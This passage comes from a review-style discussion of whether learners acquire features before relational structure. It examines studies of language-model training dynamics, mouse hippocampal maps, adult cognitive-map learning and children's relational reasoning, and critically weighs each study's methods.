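Most of the evidence from text models concerns the order in which they learn different kinds of relational structure. Ge and colleagues used a crosscoder to measure each feature's strength across 32 snapshots of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Most features belonged to one of two groups. Those in the first group existed in the network's random starting weights, weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered, and then slowly faded. Those in the second began to form near step 1,000 and usually lasted for most of the remaining snapshots. A typical feature's direction before step 1,000 was almost perpendicular to its direction afterwards.

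The training loss fell fastest before step 1,000, when few new features had formed. Ge and colleagues found that the networks were then learning how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which. The loss approached the lowest value that a model using only these two kinds of statistics could reach. The networks had therefore learned a very simple kind of structure, the links between neighbouring tokens, before they formed most of the features that a crosscoder can find.

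The first two layers of Pythia-160M were an exception, since most of their features existed from the start of training. This fits the idea that text models get their input features with little training. Earlier research has found that features in early layers often respond to single tokens, and even random weights keep different tokens apart.

After the turning point, features that respond to the previous token appeared first, mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features appeared later, mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000, as did features that depend on wider context. If a text contains "Marie Curie" and later "Marie" again, an induction feature activates at the second "Marie" and helps predict "Curie". Ge and colleagues point to earlier evidence that the induction mechanism uses the output of the previous-token mechanism, so induction features probably appeared later because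 they depend on previous-token features. Both previous-token and induction features, however, concern relations between positions in a text.

To continue "The teachers near the desk" with "are" rather than "is", a network has to identify "teachers" as plural and as the subject despite the intervening phrase "near the desk". In Pythia-160M, features for plural nouns formed before features that mark the end of such phrases. This is a closer parallel to learning sensory features before relational structure, because it compares a property of a word with a relation among several words, but it is only one grammatical task in one small model.

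Ge and colleagues also looked for a general trend from simple to complex features. They had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 randomly chosen features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (varied contexts that share a theme). The ratings correlated with the time at which each feature was strongest (*r* = 0.31), but complexity accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in timing. A feature's peak may come long after it forms, so a feature that peaks late could still have formed at step 1,000. The correlation is weak evidence about relational structure, because broad topics count as complex on this scale whether or not they involve relations.

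### From word fragments to grammatical categories

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, asked which features networks use to make verbs agree with their subjects. They trained crosscoders on snapshots of three models with about a billion parameters each: Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM. A feature's effect is the amount by which setting it to zero would weaken the network's preference for the correct verb, which they estimated from gradients. They then calculated what share of a feature's total effect belongs to each snapshot *c*:

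share(*c*) = |effect(*c*)| / Σ |effect|,

where the sum runs over the snapshots in the comparison. The table gives examples from Pythia after 1, 4 and 286 billion training tokens.

| The feature responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fragment "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
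| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early in training, the network relied mostly on particular words and word fragments, and later it relied more on whole grammatical categories. Its accuracy on agreement rose from about 50% (chance level) to more than 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens. Pythia processes about 2 million tokens per step, so this range corresponds roughly to steps 64 to 2,000, which include Ge and colleagues' turning point.

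The features kept changing long after accuracy levelled off, so much of the shift towards categories would not have appeared in an accuracy curve. Reblitz-Richardson's work on fragility started from the same limitation of accuracy.

Prepositions became important late, but Pythia may well have recognised them long before it used them to choose verbs. The study measured each feature's effect on agreement, not whether the network could recognise what the feature responds to. The shift is therefore better evidence about when the network began to use grammatical categories than about when it first represented them. Bayazit and colleagues also labelled the features by hand from examples, and features from early snapshots were harder to interpret, so some may have been more abstract than their labels suggest.

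In BLOOM, features shared by several languages gradually replaced features specific to one. After 6 billion training tokens, for example, one important feature identified main verbs only in English. The overlap between different languages' most important features fell slightly at 55 billion tokens, then rose well above its initial level by 341 billion, especially for English, French, Spanish and Portuguese. Accuracy hardly changed during that rise. Hindi shared fewer features with the other languages, and most of the shared ones responded to punctuation or brackets.

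### Verb classes before individual verbs

Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, seem to contradict this movement from particular words to categories. They found that GPT-2 small learned what groups of verbs have in common no later than it learned how individual verbs are used. They used 450 snapshots of the network and four classes of verb. "Give" and "sell", for example, can take "to" followed by a recipient, while "go" and "walk" take "to" followed by a place.

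For each verb, they averaged the network's predictions for the next word in contexts such as "sold the house to the". They compared the averages *A* and *B* for two verbs using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

*D*(*A*, *B*) = ½ KL(*A* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*B* ‖ *M*), with *M* = (*A* + *B*)/2,

where KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. *D* is zero when the network predicts the same words after both verbs. If the network first memorised individual verbs, "give" and "sell" should diverge from each other early. If it first learned the classes, "give" should diverge from "go" while staying close to "sell".

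These two classes began to differ from each other 50 steps before the verbs within each class began to diverge. In a second pair of classes, verbs such as "speak" take "with" followed by a person, and verbs such as "spray" take "with" followed by a substance. Both changes began at the same time for this pair. Differences between the classes peaked at step 3,000 for the first pair and step 1,000 for the second, but verbs in the same class continued to diverge until training ended at step 400,000.

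The 50-step lead is weaker evidence than it seems because Jian and Manning measured the two changes differently. For the classes, they used a statistical test that compares only the ranks of the divergences, so it can detect a consistent difference even when all the divergences are tiny. For individual verbs, they looked for a visible rise in the average divergence. They also took their contexts from natural sentences. Sentences about walking probably contain more words for places than sentences about giving, and those words could account for some of the early difference between classes.

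Another of their tests, on whether verbs need an object, avoids that problem by putting different verbs in the same sentence frame. In this test, differences between verb classes emerged together with differences between individual verbs. The safest conclusion is that GPT-2 did not learn individual verbs first and then generalise.

Jian and Manning also built a comparison learner that only counts which words follow each verb. In that learner, "give" and "sell" first diverged and later converged, unlike in GPT-2. This shows that the training text doesn't force classes to come first. But a learner that counts each verb separately will almost inevitably find differences between verbs at first, because small samples differ by chance. GPT-2 uses the same weights for all verbs and starts out predicting nearly the same words after each one.

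The studies by Jian and Manning and by Bayazit and colleagues can both be right, because they measured different kinds of abstraction. Bayazit and colleagues count a feature as abstract if it responds to a whole grammatical category, while Jian and Manning count knowledge as abstract if the network makes similar predictions for all members of a class. Suppose a network has one feature for "go" and another for "walk", and both make "airport" more likely. The network would treat the verbs as a class in its predictions, even though each feature responds to only one word. It could later replace the two features with a single feature for verbs of motion without changing its predictions.

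Jian and Manning's result is close to what Saxe and colleagues' theory predicts, that networks learn broad distinctions before fine ones. But the result doesn't generalise to every kind of category. Orhan and colleagues looked for a sequence among WordNet's noun categories and did not find one.

Going from general to specific is also different from going from features to relations. A verb's class is a property of the verb, but the network can learn it only from the words that accompany the verb, much as MapFormer had to learn which tokens are moves. The order in which GPT-2 learned different constructions is more relevant here. Before step 100, it began to distinguish verbs that need an object from those that don't. The verb classes came after step 100, and relative clauses after step 1,000. In "the person that they sold the land to", the network has to connect "to" with "person", several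 words earlier. The order was the same in three training runs, but it is again an order within grammar.

### Three ways to compare two countries

*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) changed the training data to see how this affected the order of learning. Networks were asked questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil has about 15 times the area, but France appears about three times as often in the training text of the OLMo-2 models. A network could choose the country with more mentions, always choose the one in a particular position in the question, or compare the areas.

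At each snapshot, the researchers fitted a simple regression to predict the network's choices from the ratio of the two countries' mentions so far, the ratio of their true areas, and a constant preference for one position. They tested the importance of each predictor by removing it and measuring how much less accurate the regression became.

They trained networks with 163 million parameters on 1.1 billion tokens of natural text mixed with different amounts of artificial text that stated correct comparisons. Preference for the more common country was strongest at step 200 and faded by step 1,000, whatever the mixture. What happened next depended on the data:

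| Share of artificial comparisons | Preference for a position | Correct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0% or 0.01% | Lasts until training ends | Never appears |
| 0.1% | Appears for a while | Begins around step 2,500 |
| 1% | Never dominates | Begins within the first 1,000 steps |

Chan and colleagues also changed how often each country appeared. In ordinary text, a few countries account for most of the mentions. When the researchers selected text in which all countries were about equally common, the frequency phase became much weaker. When they also balanced the artificial comparisons, the phase nearly disappeared and the networks learned the correct comparison earliest.

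Larger models trained on natural text alone showed a similar sequence. In OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, the preference for a position replaced reliance on frequency, but the models never progressed to the correct comparison. The 13-billion-parameter model began comparing areas after about a trillion tokens, and the 32-billion-parameter model did so after about 400 billion.

Chan and colleagues tested the largest model on nine kinds of comparison, asking in each both which item is greater and which is smaller. At the first snapshot, name frequency was the best predictor of the model's answers in 15 of the 18 cases. These included eight of the nine questions about the smaller item, where the more common name is usually wrong, so the early preference for common names was not partial knowledge of the right answer.

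To answer correctly, a network has to represent both countries' areas and compare them, and the regression can't show which of these abilities was missing. It therefore can't establish that features came before relations, even though how common a name is concerns one country and a comparison concerns two. A network might have represented the areas of France and Brazil long before it could compare them, or learned both abilities at about the same time. Probing the same snapshots for each country's area would help to distinguish these possibilities.

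### The Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose that language models acquire skills in a stable order, even when their size and training data differ, and that a combined skill appears no earlier than its parts. They call this the Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis. They tested it with 53 simple tasks and 38 combined ones. A combined task might be to change "run" to "running" and then write it in capitals.

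The models came from the OLMo, LLM360 and Pythia families and had between 410 million and 13 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues counted a skill as present from the first snapshot at which accuracy passed 80%. Copying generally came first, followed by simple changes to letters, changes to word forms, translation, and finally harder or combined tasks. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between the order in which each model learned the skills averaged 0.81, and the lowest was 0.64. The correlation was 0.87 between two models trained on very different data mixtures, one rich in computer code.

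This agreement depends heavily on the threshold. When Liu and colleagues instead looked for the snapshot at which each model reached 50% or 80% of its own best accuracy, the average correlation fell to between 0.50 and 0.53. They reasonably argue that a fixed threshold is more meaningful, because a weak model can reach half of a very poor best score without being able to do the task. But every model also tends to reach a fixed threshold later on difficult tasks, so some of the agreement may only reflect which tasks are hard. Liu and colleagues also place all tasks that a model never learns together at the end of its order, which increases the agreement between models that fail at the same tasks.

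The evidence about combined skills is weaker. In 54 of 76 cases, the combined skill appeared no earlier than either of its parts. It appeared before one part in 19 cases and before both in three. The test is biased towards the hypothesis, because an answer counts as right only if the model gets every step right, so a combined task will rarely be easier than its parts. Ties also count as support. Combined tasks that a model never learns, such as many that involve spelling a word backwards, might count as support too, if Liu and colleagues treat them here as they do when comparing models.

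The exceptions don't clearly refute the hypothesis either. In all three cases where the combined skill came before both of its parts, the task involved finding a first letter. The simple version of that task uses phrases such as "the cat went up the tree", while the combined versions use single words, so the simple task may have been harder than the corresponding step in the combined one.

Most of the other studies concern an earlier period of training. Liu and colleagues used snapshots roughly 20 billion tokens apart. Pythia passes the turning point near step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens, and its accuracy on agreement levels off by 4 billion. The two groups of studies therefore hardly overlap in the training they cover, and the hypothesis is so far mainly about skills that come after basic grammar.

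Evidence from the earlier period still gives some support to the claim of a stable order. The Dutch speech models and GPT-2 each learned in a similar order when training began from different random weights. In Chan and colleagues' experiments, the phases mostly appeared in the same order, though changing the data or model size could remove one. Second-round HuBERT is the clearest reason for caution, because a different training target made several kinds of learning happen more in parallel.

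A stable order also doesn't show that the early skills are necessary for the later ones. Networks usually went through a phase of preferring one position before they learned to compare areas, but with 1% artificial comparisons they learned to compare areas without that phase. The case for dependency is stronger for previous-token and induction features, because researchers have some evidence of how one mechanism uses the other.

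Liu and colleagues also found that tasks with similar internal representations had similar learning curves. They used this similarity to predict how accuracy on a combined task would develop from the curves of simple tasks and other combined tasks. Depending on the model, the predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variation. When they used only simple tasks, the average error in predicted accuracy rose by 13.5 percentage points. Simple skills therefore don't fully determine when a model learns to combine them.

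### Frequency as a rival explanation

The order might have little to do with features, relations or dependencies if networks simply learn common things first. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, followed the loss on individual tokens in their contexts, over more than 110 training runs with models of up to 6 billion parameters. For most of training, the loss on a given token barely changes. It then falls over a short period, roughly as

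loss(*t*) ≈ final loss + Δ[1 − σ(*k*(*t* − τ))],

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, Δ is the total drop, *k* is its steepness, and τ is the time at which the model learns the token. A token had a similar τ in runs that started from different random weights, and frequent tokens tended to have earlier ones than rare tokens.

Frequency could explain much of the agreement between language models, because large collections of text have similar word frequencies. It could also make features appear before relations even if neither depends on the other. If two unrelated words each make up one in every 1,000 words of text, the second will directly follow the first about once in a million words. English has about 40 speech sounds, so a single long sentence may contain most of them. A network therefore gets far more practice with each sound than with most combinations of words.

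Frequency can't easily explain why speech models learn grammar late. A sentence of ten words has nine grammatical links, so links are almost as numerous as words. Some kinds of link, such as the one between a subject and its verb, occur in nearly every sentence and are much more common than most individual words. If only frequency determined the order, models should learn these links before they can recognise rare words. The available curves don't test this, because they average over common and rare items. Orhan and colleagues say they didn't separate their results by frequency, and Jian and Manning acknowledge that frequency could explain the order in which GPT-2 learned constructions.

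Chan and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that frequency affects learning, because they changed the frequency themselves. But they had to choose different text to balance the countries, which also changed the topics in the training data. Frequency also can't explain why the two larger OLMo-2 models learned to compare areas and the two smaller ones didn't, although all four trained on natural text from the same project.

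Averaging could also make features and structure seem to be learned together when they are learned in sequence. Wang and colleagues found that the smooth decline in a model's overall loss is the sum of many short drops at different times. The overlapping curves for words and grammar in speech models could likewise combine many separate steps. A network might learn to recognise a common word, then its grammatical links, and go through the same two steps much later for a rare word. Averaged over all words, recognition and grammar would seem to improve together, even though recognition came first for every word.

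To check for this, researchers could group the words in the Dutch recordings by frequency and plot a curve for each group. To separate dependency from frequency, they could also add recordings of some rare words spoken in isolation, which would give the network more practice at recognising those words but no new evidence about how they combine with others. If the network learned their grammatical links sooner than those of equally rare words without the extra recordings, better recognition would be the likely reason.

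## Learning in mice, adults and children

Speech models start with random weights, so researchers can follow how they learn both sounds and grammar from the beginning. Adult mice and people can already see and tell objects apart, so experiments on them mostly show how a learner builds new structure from features it already has, much like the version of the digit room that uses symbols instead of images. Children are still learning both features and structure, but researchers can't save a child's state at each stage as they can with a model. They usually compare children of different ages instead, which makes it harder to measure the order in which features and structure emerge.

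### Places that look the same to a mouse

Sun, Winnubst and colleagues (2025), in *Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus*, recorded thousands of neurons in each of 11 mice over days or weeks of learning. Each mouse ran on a ball while screens showed it a corridor 230 cm long. It could get water at a near spot on some runs and at a far spot on others, and a patterned stretch of wall early in the corridor showed which. Everything else looked the same on every run, including the markings at the two reward spots, so the mouse had to remember the pattern after passing it to lick only at the right spot.

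The corridor is aliased because its four plain grey stretches look alike and every point beyond the pattern looks the same on near and far runs. The mice first licked everywhere, then mainly at the two reward spots. Next they learned to stop licking once they had received water, and finally they licked only at the correct spot. These habits overlapped and faded gradually.

To follow the map in the brain, Sun and colleagues divided the corridor into 5 cm pieces and averaged each neuron's activity in each piece. They then correlated the activity at one place with the activity at another. A high correlation means that these neurons respond to the two places in much the same way, and a correlation near zero means that they respond to them as if they were unrelated. The average order was as follows:

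| Places compared | Change over training |
|---|---|
| The patterned stretch on near and far runs | Different from the first session, and more so later |
| The four grey stretches | Moderately similar at first in most mice, much less so by the third session |
| The stretch before the far spot, on near and far runs | Separated later |
| The stretch before the near spot, on near and far runs | Usually separated last |
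| The start and end of the corridor, on near and far runs | Stayed similar in most mice |

The start stayed similar because a mouse can't know which kind of run it is on until it sees the pattern.

Places that looked different thus came to have different activity earlier than places that differed only in their position or in what had preceded them. "Features first" predicts this order, but the mice could presumably see the patterns well on the first day, so their early response is little evidence of how they learned to see them. The activity for the two patterns also kept separating while the mice learned the rest of the corridor. This is more informative, because it means the hippocampus was still adjusting its response to a visible feature as it built the map, though the experiment did not test whether either change helped the other. The order is also an average, and in some mice the activity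 for near and far runs was already quite different at the start.

### Which models take the same path

Sun and colleagues represented the same corridor as a sequence of symbols, one for each 10 cm, and trained several kinds of model to predict the sequence. The models were given these symbols as input, so none of them had to learn the sensory features.

| Model | Separates places that look alike? | In the same order as the mice? |
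|---|---|---|
| Clone-structured graph | Yes | Yes |
| Recurrent network whose units compete to be active | Yes | No |
| Spiking network with a local learning rule | Yes | No |
| Ordinary recurrent network | No | – |
| LSTM (a recurrent network with a longer memory) | Only with an added penalty for similar activity | – |
| Transformer | No | – |

The ordinary recurrent networks, LSTMs and transformers still predicted the next symbol accurately, so they must have carried some information about which kind of run they were on. Their activity on different kinds of run could still largely overlap, because the output depends on only some directions in that activity. A probe might well have detected the map in these networks even though the correlation measure did not. The measure is useful for comparing a model with a mouse, but it is a poor test of whether a model has learned the map at all.

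The clone-structured graph, which gives each symbol several hidden states, was the only model that consistently learned to separate the stretch before the far spot first and the stretch before the near spot second. This match with the mice is less impressive than it sounds, because it depends on how the researchers encoded the water. The mice saw the marking and tasted the water at the same time, but the graph can take only one symbol at a time. When Sun and colleagues put the water before the marking instead of after it, the graph often learned the two stretches in the opposite order, probably because this moved a useful clue, whether the mouse had just received water, one step further from the far spot. The final map was the same either way.

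### A familiar corridor with new patterns

Three of the mice then learned new pairs of patterns in the same corridor, taking an average of 147 trials per pair, compared with 483 for the original one. Their neural activity was much the same as before except at the patterns. "Structure first" predicts this for an experienced learner, who should learn new symbols quickly in a familiar layout. But Sun and colleagues had no comparison group that learned new patterns in a new layout, so some of the improvement may have come from general practice at the task.

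They also lengthened the grey stretches on occasional runs. On near runs, neurons that normally fired just before the near spot kept firing through the extra distance. On far runs, the activity jumped ahead to the pattern that normally came before the far spot, then switched back when the mouse saw the marking of the near spot. In a trained animal, at least, the map's structure can supply a position when the walls give no information, and a visible feature can correct the map.

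### Specific maps before a shared one

Teaching people two maps with the same layout but different contents lets researchers test when the brain represents the layout by itself. Baram, Nili and colleagues (2026), in *An abstract relational map emerges in the human medial prefrontal cortex*, taught 23 adults two maps of the same 17 objects. The links formed the same layout in both maps, but the objects occupied different positions. A red or blue background showed which map applied. Participants learned which objects were linked, then practised finding routes and judging distances, without ever seeing either map laid out.

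After three days of training, the participants lay in a scanner and looked at objects one at a time. Occasionally they had to choose which of two objects was fewer steps away from a third. They chose correctly about 79% of the time, so they already knew both maps fairly well. All but one returned for a second scan between a day and a week later.

Baram and colleagues used repetition suppression, the tendency of a brain area to respond less to an item that it represents similarly to the previous one. If an area holds a map, its response to an object should be weaker when the previous object was nearby on that map. To find the shared layout, they looked at moments when the background had just changed. For example, a ring on the blue map might follow a bed on the red map. These unrelated pictures may occupy the same position in the layout. An area that responds less when the positions match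 must represent positions separately from objects.

In the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, the researchers found signs of the map currently in use only at the first scan, and signs of the map participants were supposed to ignore at both scans. The differences between these conditions were not significant, so we can't conclude that the map in use had disappeared by the second scan. In the medial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, a sign of the shared layout emerged between the two scans.

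The result suggests that people learn relational structure itself in sequence, first particular maps and then a layout that they share. Kemp and colleagues' ideal learner behaves similarly when it has plenty of evidence about only two instances. The cause of the change is less clear. Several days had passed, but the participants had also practised on both maps during the first scan. Baram and colleagues attribute the new map to consolidation, the reorganisation of memories over time, but they had no comparison group that could separate the effects of waiting and practice.

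They also compared patterns of activity across the same area, and again found a stronger trace of the shared layout at the second scan. This is weaker support than a repeat with new participants would be, because the researchers used the same scans for both analyses and chose where to look based on the first. Baram and colleagues call for such a repeat, and suggest teaching people a third map to test whether the abstract one helps them learn it.

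### Carrying a layout over to new pictures

An earlier behavioural experiment did use a third map. In *Transferring structural knowledge across cognitive maps in humans and models* (Mark, Moran and colleagues, 2020), 60 people learned two maps of pictures on one day and a third, with new pictures, on the next. For half of them, the first two maps were hexagonal grids, in which every picture has six neighbours. For the others, the first two maps were tightly linked clusters with a few connections between them. On the second day everyone learned a hexagonal grid, one pair of neighbouring pictures at a time, and the researchers left some pairs out.

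Participants then judged which of two pictures was closer to a target. The two were equally far away according to the pairs participants had seen, but one was closer if a missing link existed, which someone who expected a hexagonal grid could work out. People who had learned hexagonal grids the day before were right 54% of the time, and the others 50%, which is chance. The average was low because most of the group apparently made little use of the layout, though a few people answered very reliably.

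A learner could also fill in missing links by blurring together the ones it has seen, without knowing any layout beforehand. Mark and colleagues built such a model, and it did better than chance. But its performance didn't depend on what it had learned the day before, so it can't explain why the two groups differed. Every participant also came to the second day with some layout in mind, so the experiment can't show whether the right expectation helped the hexagonal group or the wrong one hurt the cluster group.

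In a second experiment, with 20 people in each group, everyone learned a map made of clusters on the second day. Those who had learned cluster maps before reached their targets in fewer steps and spent less time studying each pair. They also tended to choose pictures that connected two clusters, even when this took them further from the target. They had carried over a habit that usually works in cluster maps, along with knowledge of the layout itself or perhaps instead of it.

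These are the best cases in this section of people learning structure before they learn a particular map. They don't show whether people learn structure before features, because the participants could already recognise every picture when they started.

### The same facts in a different order

Liang and Summerfield, in *How does curriculum learning influence cognitive map formation?*, varied the order in which people learned a map's links. Their 182 participants learned two maps, one of household items and one of fruit and vegetables. Some participants had 5 by 5 maps with edges, while others had 4 by 4 maps that wrapped around, so that a step off one side led to the opposite side. Training covered only single steps, such as learning that the newspaper is to the right of the washing machine.

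Participants learned one map in blocks that each covered the steps within a single row or column, and the other in blocks of steps scattered across the map. By the end, they had practised every step equally often on both maps. On the third day, they had to make two-step journeys and judge which of two items was closer to a third.

| Average accuracy | One row or column at a time | Scattered steps |
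|---|---|---|
| Single steps during training | 91% | 83% |
| Two-step journeys | 56% | 64% |
| Two-step journeys around a corner | 50% | 61% |
| Two-step journeys in a straight line | 62% | 66% |
| Judging which item is closer | 68% | 74% |

The row-by-row schedule led to higher accuracy in training but worse performance on almost everything that required a map. When participants with the edged maps later dragged the items into position on a screen, the two schedules gave about the same result, possibly because people could work out the layout with all the items in view.

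Liang and Summerfield suggest that people on the row-by-row schedule learned each row or column as a separate fragment and then struggled to join the fragments. This fits the larger difference on journeys around a corner, but not two other results. People who had learned a row in one piece should have been at least as good at moving along it, yet they were worse. Keeping the rows and columns further apart in time should also have made the fragments harder to join, but it made no difference.

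People may also have put in less effort because successive steps were too easy. One reviewer for *eLife*, which published the paper, found the effect highly compelling but pointed out that this explanation had not been ruled out. Another contrasted the result with an experiment by Berens and Bird, in which people learned a ranking from pairs of neighbouring items and made better inferences when they learned the pairs in ranking order than in mixed order. The reviewer suspected that learning which of two items ranks higher differs from learning which items go together.

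Rydel's linear models showed that a learner can lack a map because its facts don't determine one. Here both schedules presented the same facts, and people still formed better or worse maps. But the schedules differed only in the order of the links. An experiment on both features and structure would need things that people must learn to tell apart, such as similar textures, instead of washing machines and fruit. It could then test whether knowing where a texture belongs helps people recognise it.

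### From looks to relations

Evidence from children seems at first to support "features first". The psychologist Dedre Gentner and her colleagues have long argued for a relational shift, in which children first match things that look alike and later match things that play the same role. In Gentner and Rattermann's (1991) account, summarised in Gentner (1995), infants first notice overall similarity, such as that between two rolling red balls. Children's first partial matches are between objects that resemble each other, and matches based on relations alone come later.

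When Gentner asked what "a tape recorder is like a camera" means, 6-year-olds said, for example, that both are black. Nine-year-olds and adults mostly said that both can record something for later. In an experiment by Gentner and Toupin, 6-year-olds heard a simple story and acted it out again with new characters. They did well when each new character looked like the one whose part it took, but very badly when similar-looking characters took different parts. Hall and Waxman found that children also favored appearance when learning words. Given a new word for a doll riding in a car, children applied it to another doll that looked similar rather than to a different-looking doll that was also riding in a car.

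All three experiments put appearance in conflict with relations and recorded which one children used. A 6-year-old who says that both machines are black may also know that both record things, so the experiments are good evidence about what children rely on but weaker evidence about when they learn a relation. The psychologist Goswami disputed the relational shift itself, and Rattermann and Gentner defended it in *More evidence for a relational shift in the development of analogy* (1998) with another task, in which children had to match causes.

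Christie and Gentner (2014) showed children a card with two identical shapes, then two more cards, one with a new pair of identical shapes and one with two different shapes. The children had to choose the card that was more like the first. Neither choice contained any of the original shapes, so a matching shape could not distract them from the relation. Children of about four and a half chose the identical pair more often than chance, but 2- and 3-year-olds did not. This is better evidence that younger children lack the relation, or at least don't readily use it.

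The 3-year-olds passed after a little practice in calling pairs "same" or "different". They needed 11 pairs on average to learn the labels, while most 2-year-olds failed to learn them even after 24 pairs.

### When unfamiliar shapes get in the way

The age at which children pass depends on the shapes. Shivaram, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Language in Forming the Concepts Same and Different*, gave 4-year-olds a harder version of the task. The first card sometimes showed two different shapes, and the child then had to choose the card with another mismatched pair. Without training or feedback, the children were right 68% of the time in one experiment and 72% in another, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet Kroupin and Carey had earlier found that children of four and a half did worse than chance on a similar test. Hochmann and colleagues had also found that 4-year-olds failed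 even with feedback or practice, and that children succeeded at an average age of five and a half.

Shivaram and colleagues repeated simple shapes, such as triangles and circles, in new colours, while the two earlier groups used new and often complicated shapes every time. Other studies have found that children do worse on relational tasks when the objects are complex or unfamiliar. The layout of the cards also differed between the studies, so the shapes may not be the whole explanation. But if they are a large part of it, the age at which children show they know a relation depends on how easily they can take in the objects it relates.

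Similar features can also help children notice relations. *Spatial Alignment Facilitates Visual Comparison in Children* reviews evidence that children compare two scenes more readily when the objects in them look alike. These comparisons help them notice what the scenes have in common, and they can then match scenes whose objects look quite different. Matching by appearance may thus be a step towards matching by relation rather than an error to outgrow.

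Whether a neural network can generalise a relation can depend on how it represents objects. In *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020) trained small networks to judge whether two items were the same, then tested them on items absent from training. The networks could not generalise when each item had its own input unit, because a new item activated a unit whose weights had not been trained. They could learn the relation in a general form when each item was a random pattern across many units, or a pattern learned in another task. With such patterns, a network trained only on single pairs could even compare one pair with another, as in the card task. These networks received a fixed code for every item, so they learned a relation over features they were given.

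### Infants and toddlers who do better

Results from much younger children complicate the simple account of a shift. *Prelinguistic Relational Concepts* (Ferry, Hespos and Gentner, 2015) tested infants of 7 and 9 months, who tend to look longer at something new. In the first experiment, 26 infants saw one pair of toys, either identical or different, for 40 seconds in total. They then saw two new pairs side by side, one identical and one different. The infants showed no preference for the kind of pair they had not seen before. The experiment therefore did not replicate a well-known result from 1991, which many researchers had taken as evidence that babies represent "same" and "different" from the start.

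In the second experiment, 64 infants saw four pairs instead of one, and this time they generalised to new toys. The learning period lasted less than ten minutes (Anderson, 2022). According to Gentner (2021), even 3-month-olds show signs of the same ability. Infants apparently don't begin with these relations, but they can extract them by comparing examples.

Ferry and colleagues also found that earlier experience with individual toys disrupted learning. The infants failed when a test pair contained toys that had become interesting to them. Knowing the objects better made the relation harder to learn, probably because the infants attended to the toys themselves and not to how they matched. Features can therefore delay the learning of relational structure either by being too hard to take in or by being too interesting.

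Walker and Gopnik (2013), in *Toddlers Infer Higher-Order Relational Principles in Causal Learning*, asked when children can learn that two matching blocks, whatever their colour, make a toy work. GeekDad's *In Your 2-Year-Old* (2015) describes the procedure. An experimenter put pairs of blocks on a box that played music. For some children any two identical blocks started the music, and for others any two different blocks did. After watching pairs that worked and pairs that didn't, the children chose a pair to start the music themselves. Toddlers aged 18 to 30 months succeeded. In *The early emergence and puzzling decline of relational reasoning*, Walker, Bridgers and Gopnik (2016) reported that 3-year-olds failed.

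| Age | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 7 and 9 months | Looking at toys, after one example | No sign of the relation |
| 7 and 9 months | Looking at toys, after four examples | Generalise to new toys |
| 18–30 months | Choosing blocks for the music box | Succeed |
| 3 years | Choosing blocks for the music box | Fail |
| 3 years | Matching cards, without help | Fail |
| 3 years | Matching cards, after learning the labels | Succeed |
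| 4 years | Matching cards, without help | Succeed with simple shapes; fail in other studies |

Differences between the tests could explain most of the changes in this table. Shivaram and colleagues point out that the infants repeatedly saw a few well-aligned examples of just one relation and had to remember it only briefly. They suspect that what the infants learned soon faded. A child matching cards gets no examples and has to think of the relation unprompted. Looking longer at a pair is also much easier than choosing one. The table therefore doesn't show that children grasp a relation at 7 months, lose it at 3 years and regain it at 4. The music box is the exception, because toddlers and 3-year-olds took essentially the same test and the 3-year-olds did worse.

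### Knowledge, capacity and learned biases

Gentner attributes the relational shift to growing knowledge, arguing that children compare things in the same way as adults but know fewer relations. She supported this by simulating children's performance with a computer model of comparison, varying only the model's knowledge and not its matching process. The effect of teaching 3-year-olds the words "same" and "different" fits this view well. So does Shivaram and colleagues' second experiment, where children who used these words both times they explained a choice had been right 98% of the time, against 58% for children who never used them. However, that link is only a correlation, and it was weaker and not statistically significant in the first experiment. Some children also passed without using the words.

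Other psychologists attribute children's improvement to processing capacity. *Children's Failure in Analogical Reasoning Tasks* describes this view, that children improve as their working memory grows and they get better at ignoring tempting matches. It fits Gentner and Toupin's story, where a child has to resist pairing characters that look alike. It doesn't explain the music box results, because 3-year-olds have more working memory and self-control than toddlers. Capacity could still be part of the explanation if older children have stronger habits to resist.

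Both remaining explanations assume that they do. Hoyos, Shao and Gentner proposed that children around three are focused on learning nouns, which draws their attention to individual objects. If so, the decline should be smaller in children who learn a language with more emphasis on verbs, such as Mandarin. *The paradox of relational development is not universal* addresses this prediction and reports that abstract reasoning develops differently across cultures. Such a difference is hard to attribute to verbs alone, because children in China and the United States differ in many ways besides language.

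The other proposal, which Carstensen calls the "rational learner" view, is that children keep the relational concepts they had as toddlers but learn not to expect relations to matter. In everyday life, what a thing does usually depends on what kind of thing it is. A child who has noticed this would reasonably suspect that a particular block starts the music, and would need more evidence before considering that a pair of blocks does. This expectation is general knowledge, like the overhypotheses that Kemp and colleagues describe, and here it slows the learner down.

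Goddu and Gopnik, in *Toddlers and preschoolers use relational concepts to solve problems*, describe evidence that fits this view. Preschoolers quickly learned relations such as "bigger than" and "opposite of" when someone presented them as before-and-after changes that a person had caused. Without that framing, the children went back to matching objects. They had evidently been able to represent the relations all along. The age at which a child first passes a matching task is therefore only an upper limit on when the child learned the relation, which may have been much earlier.
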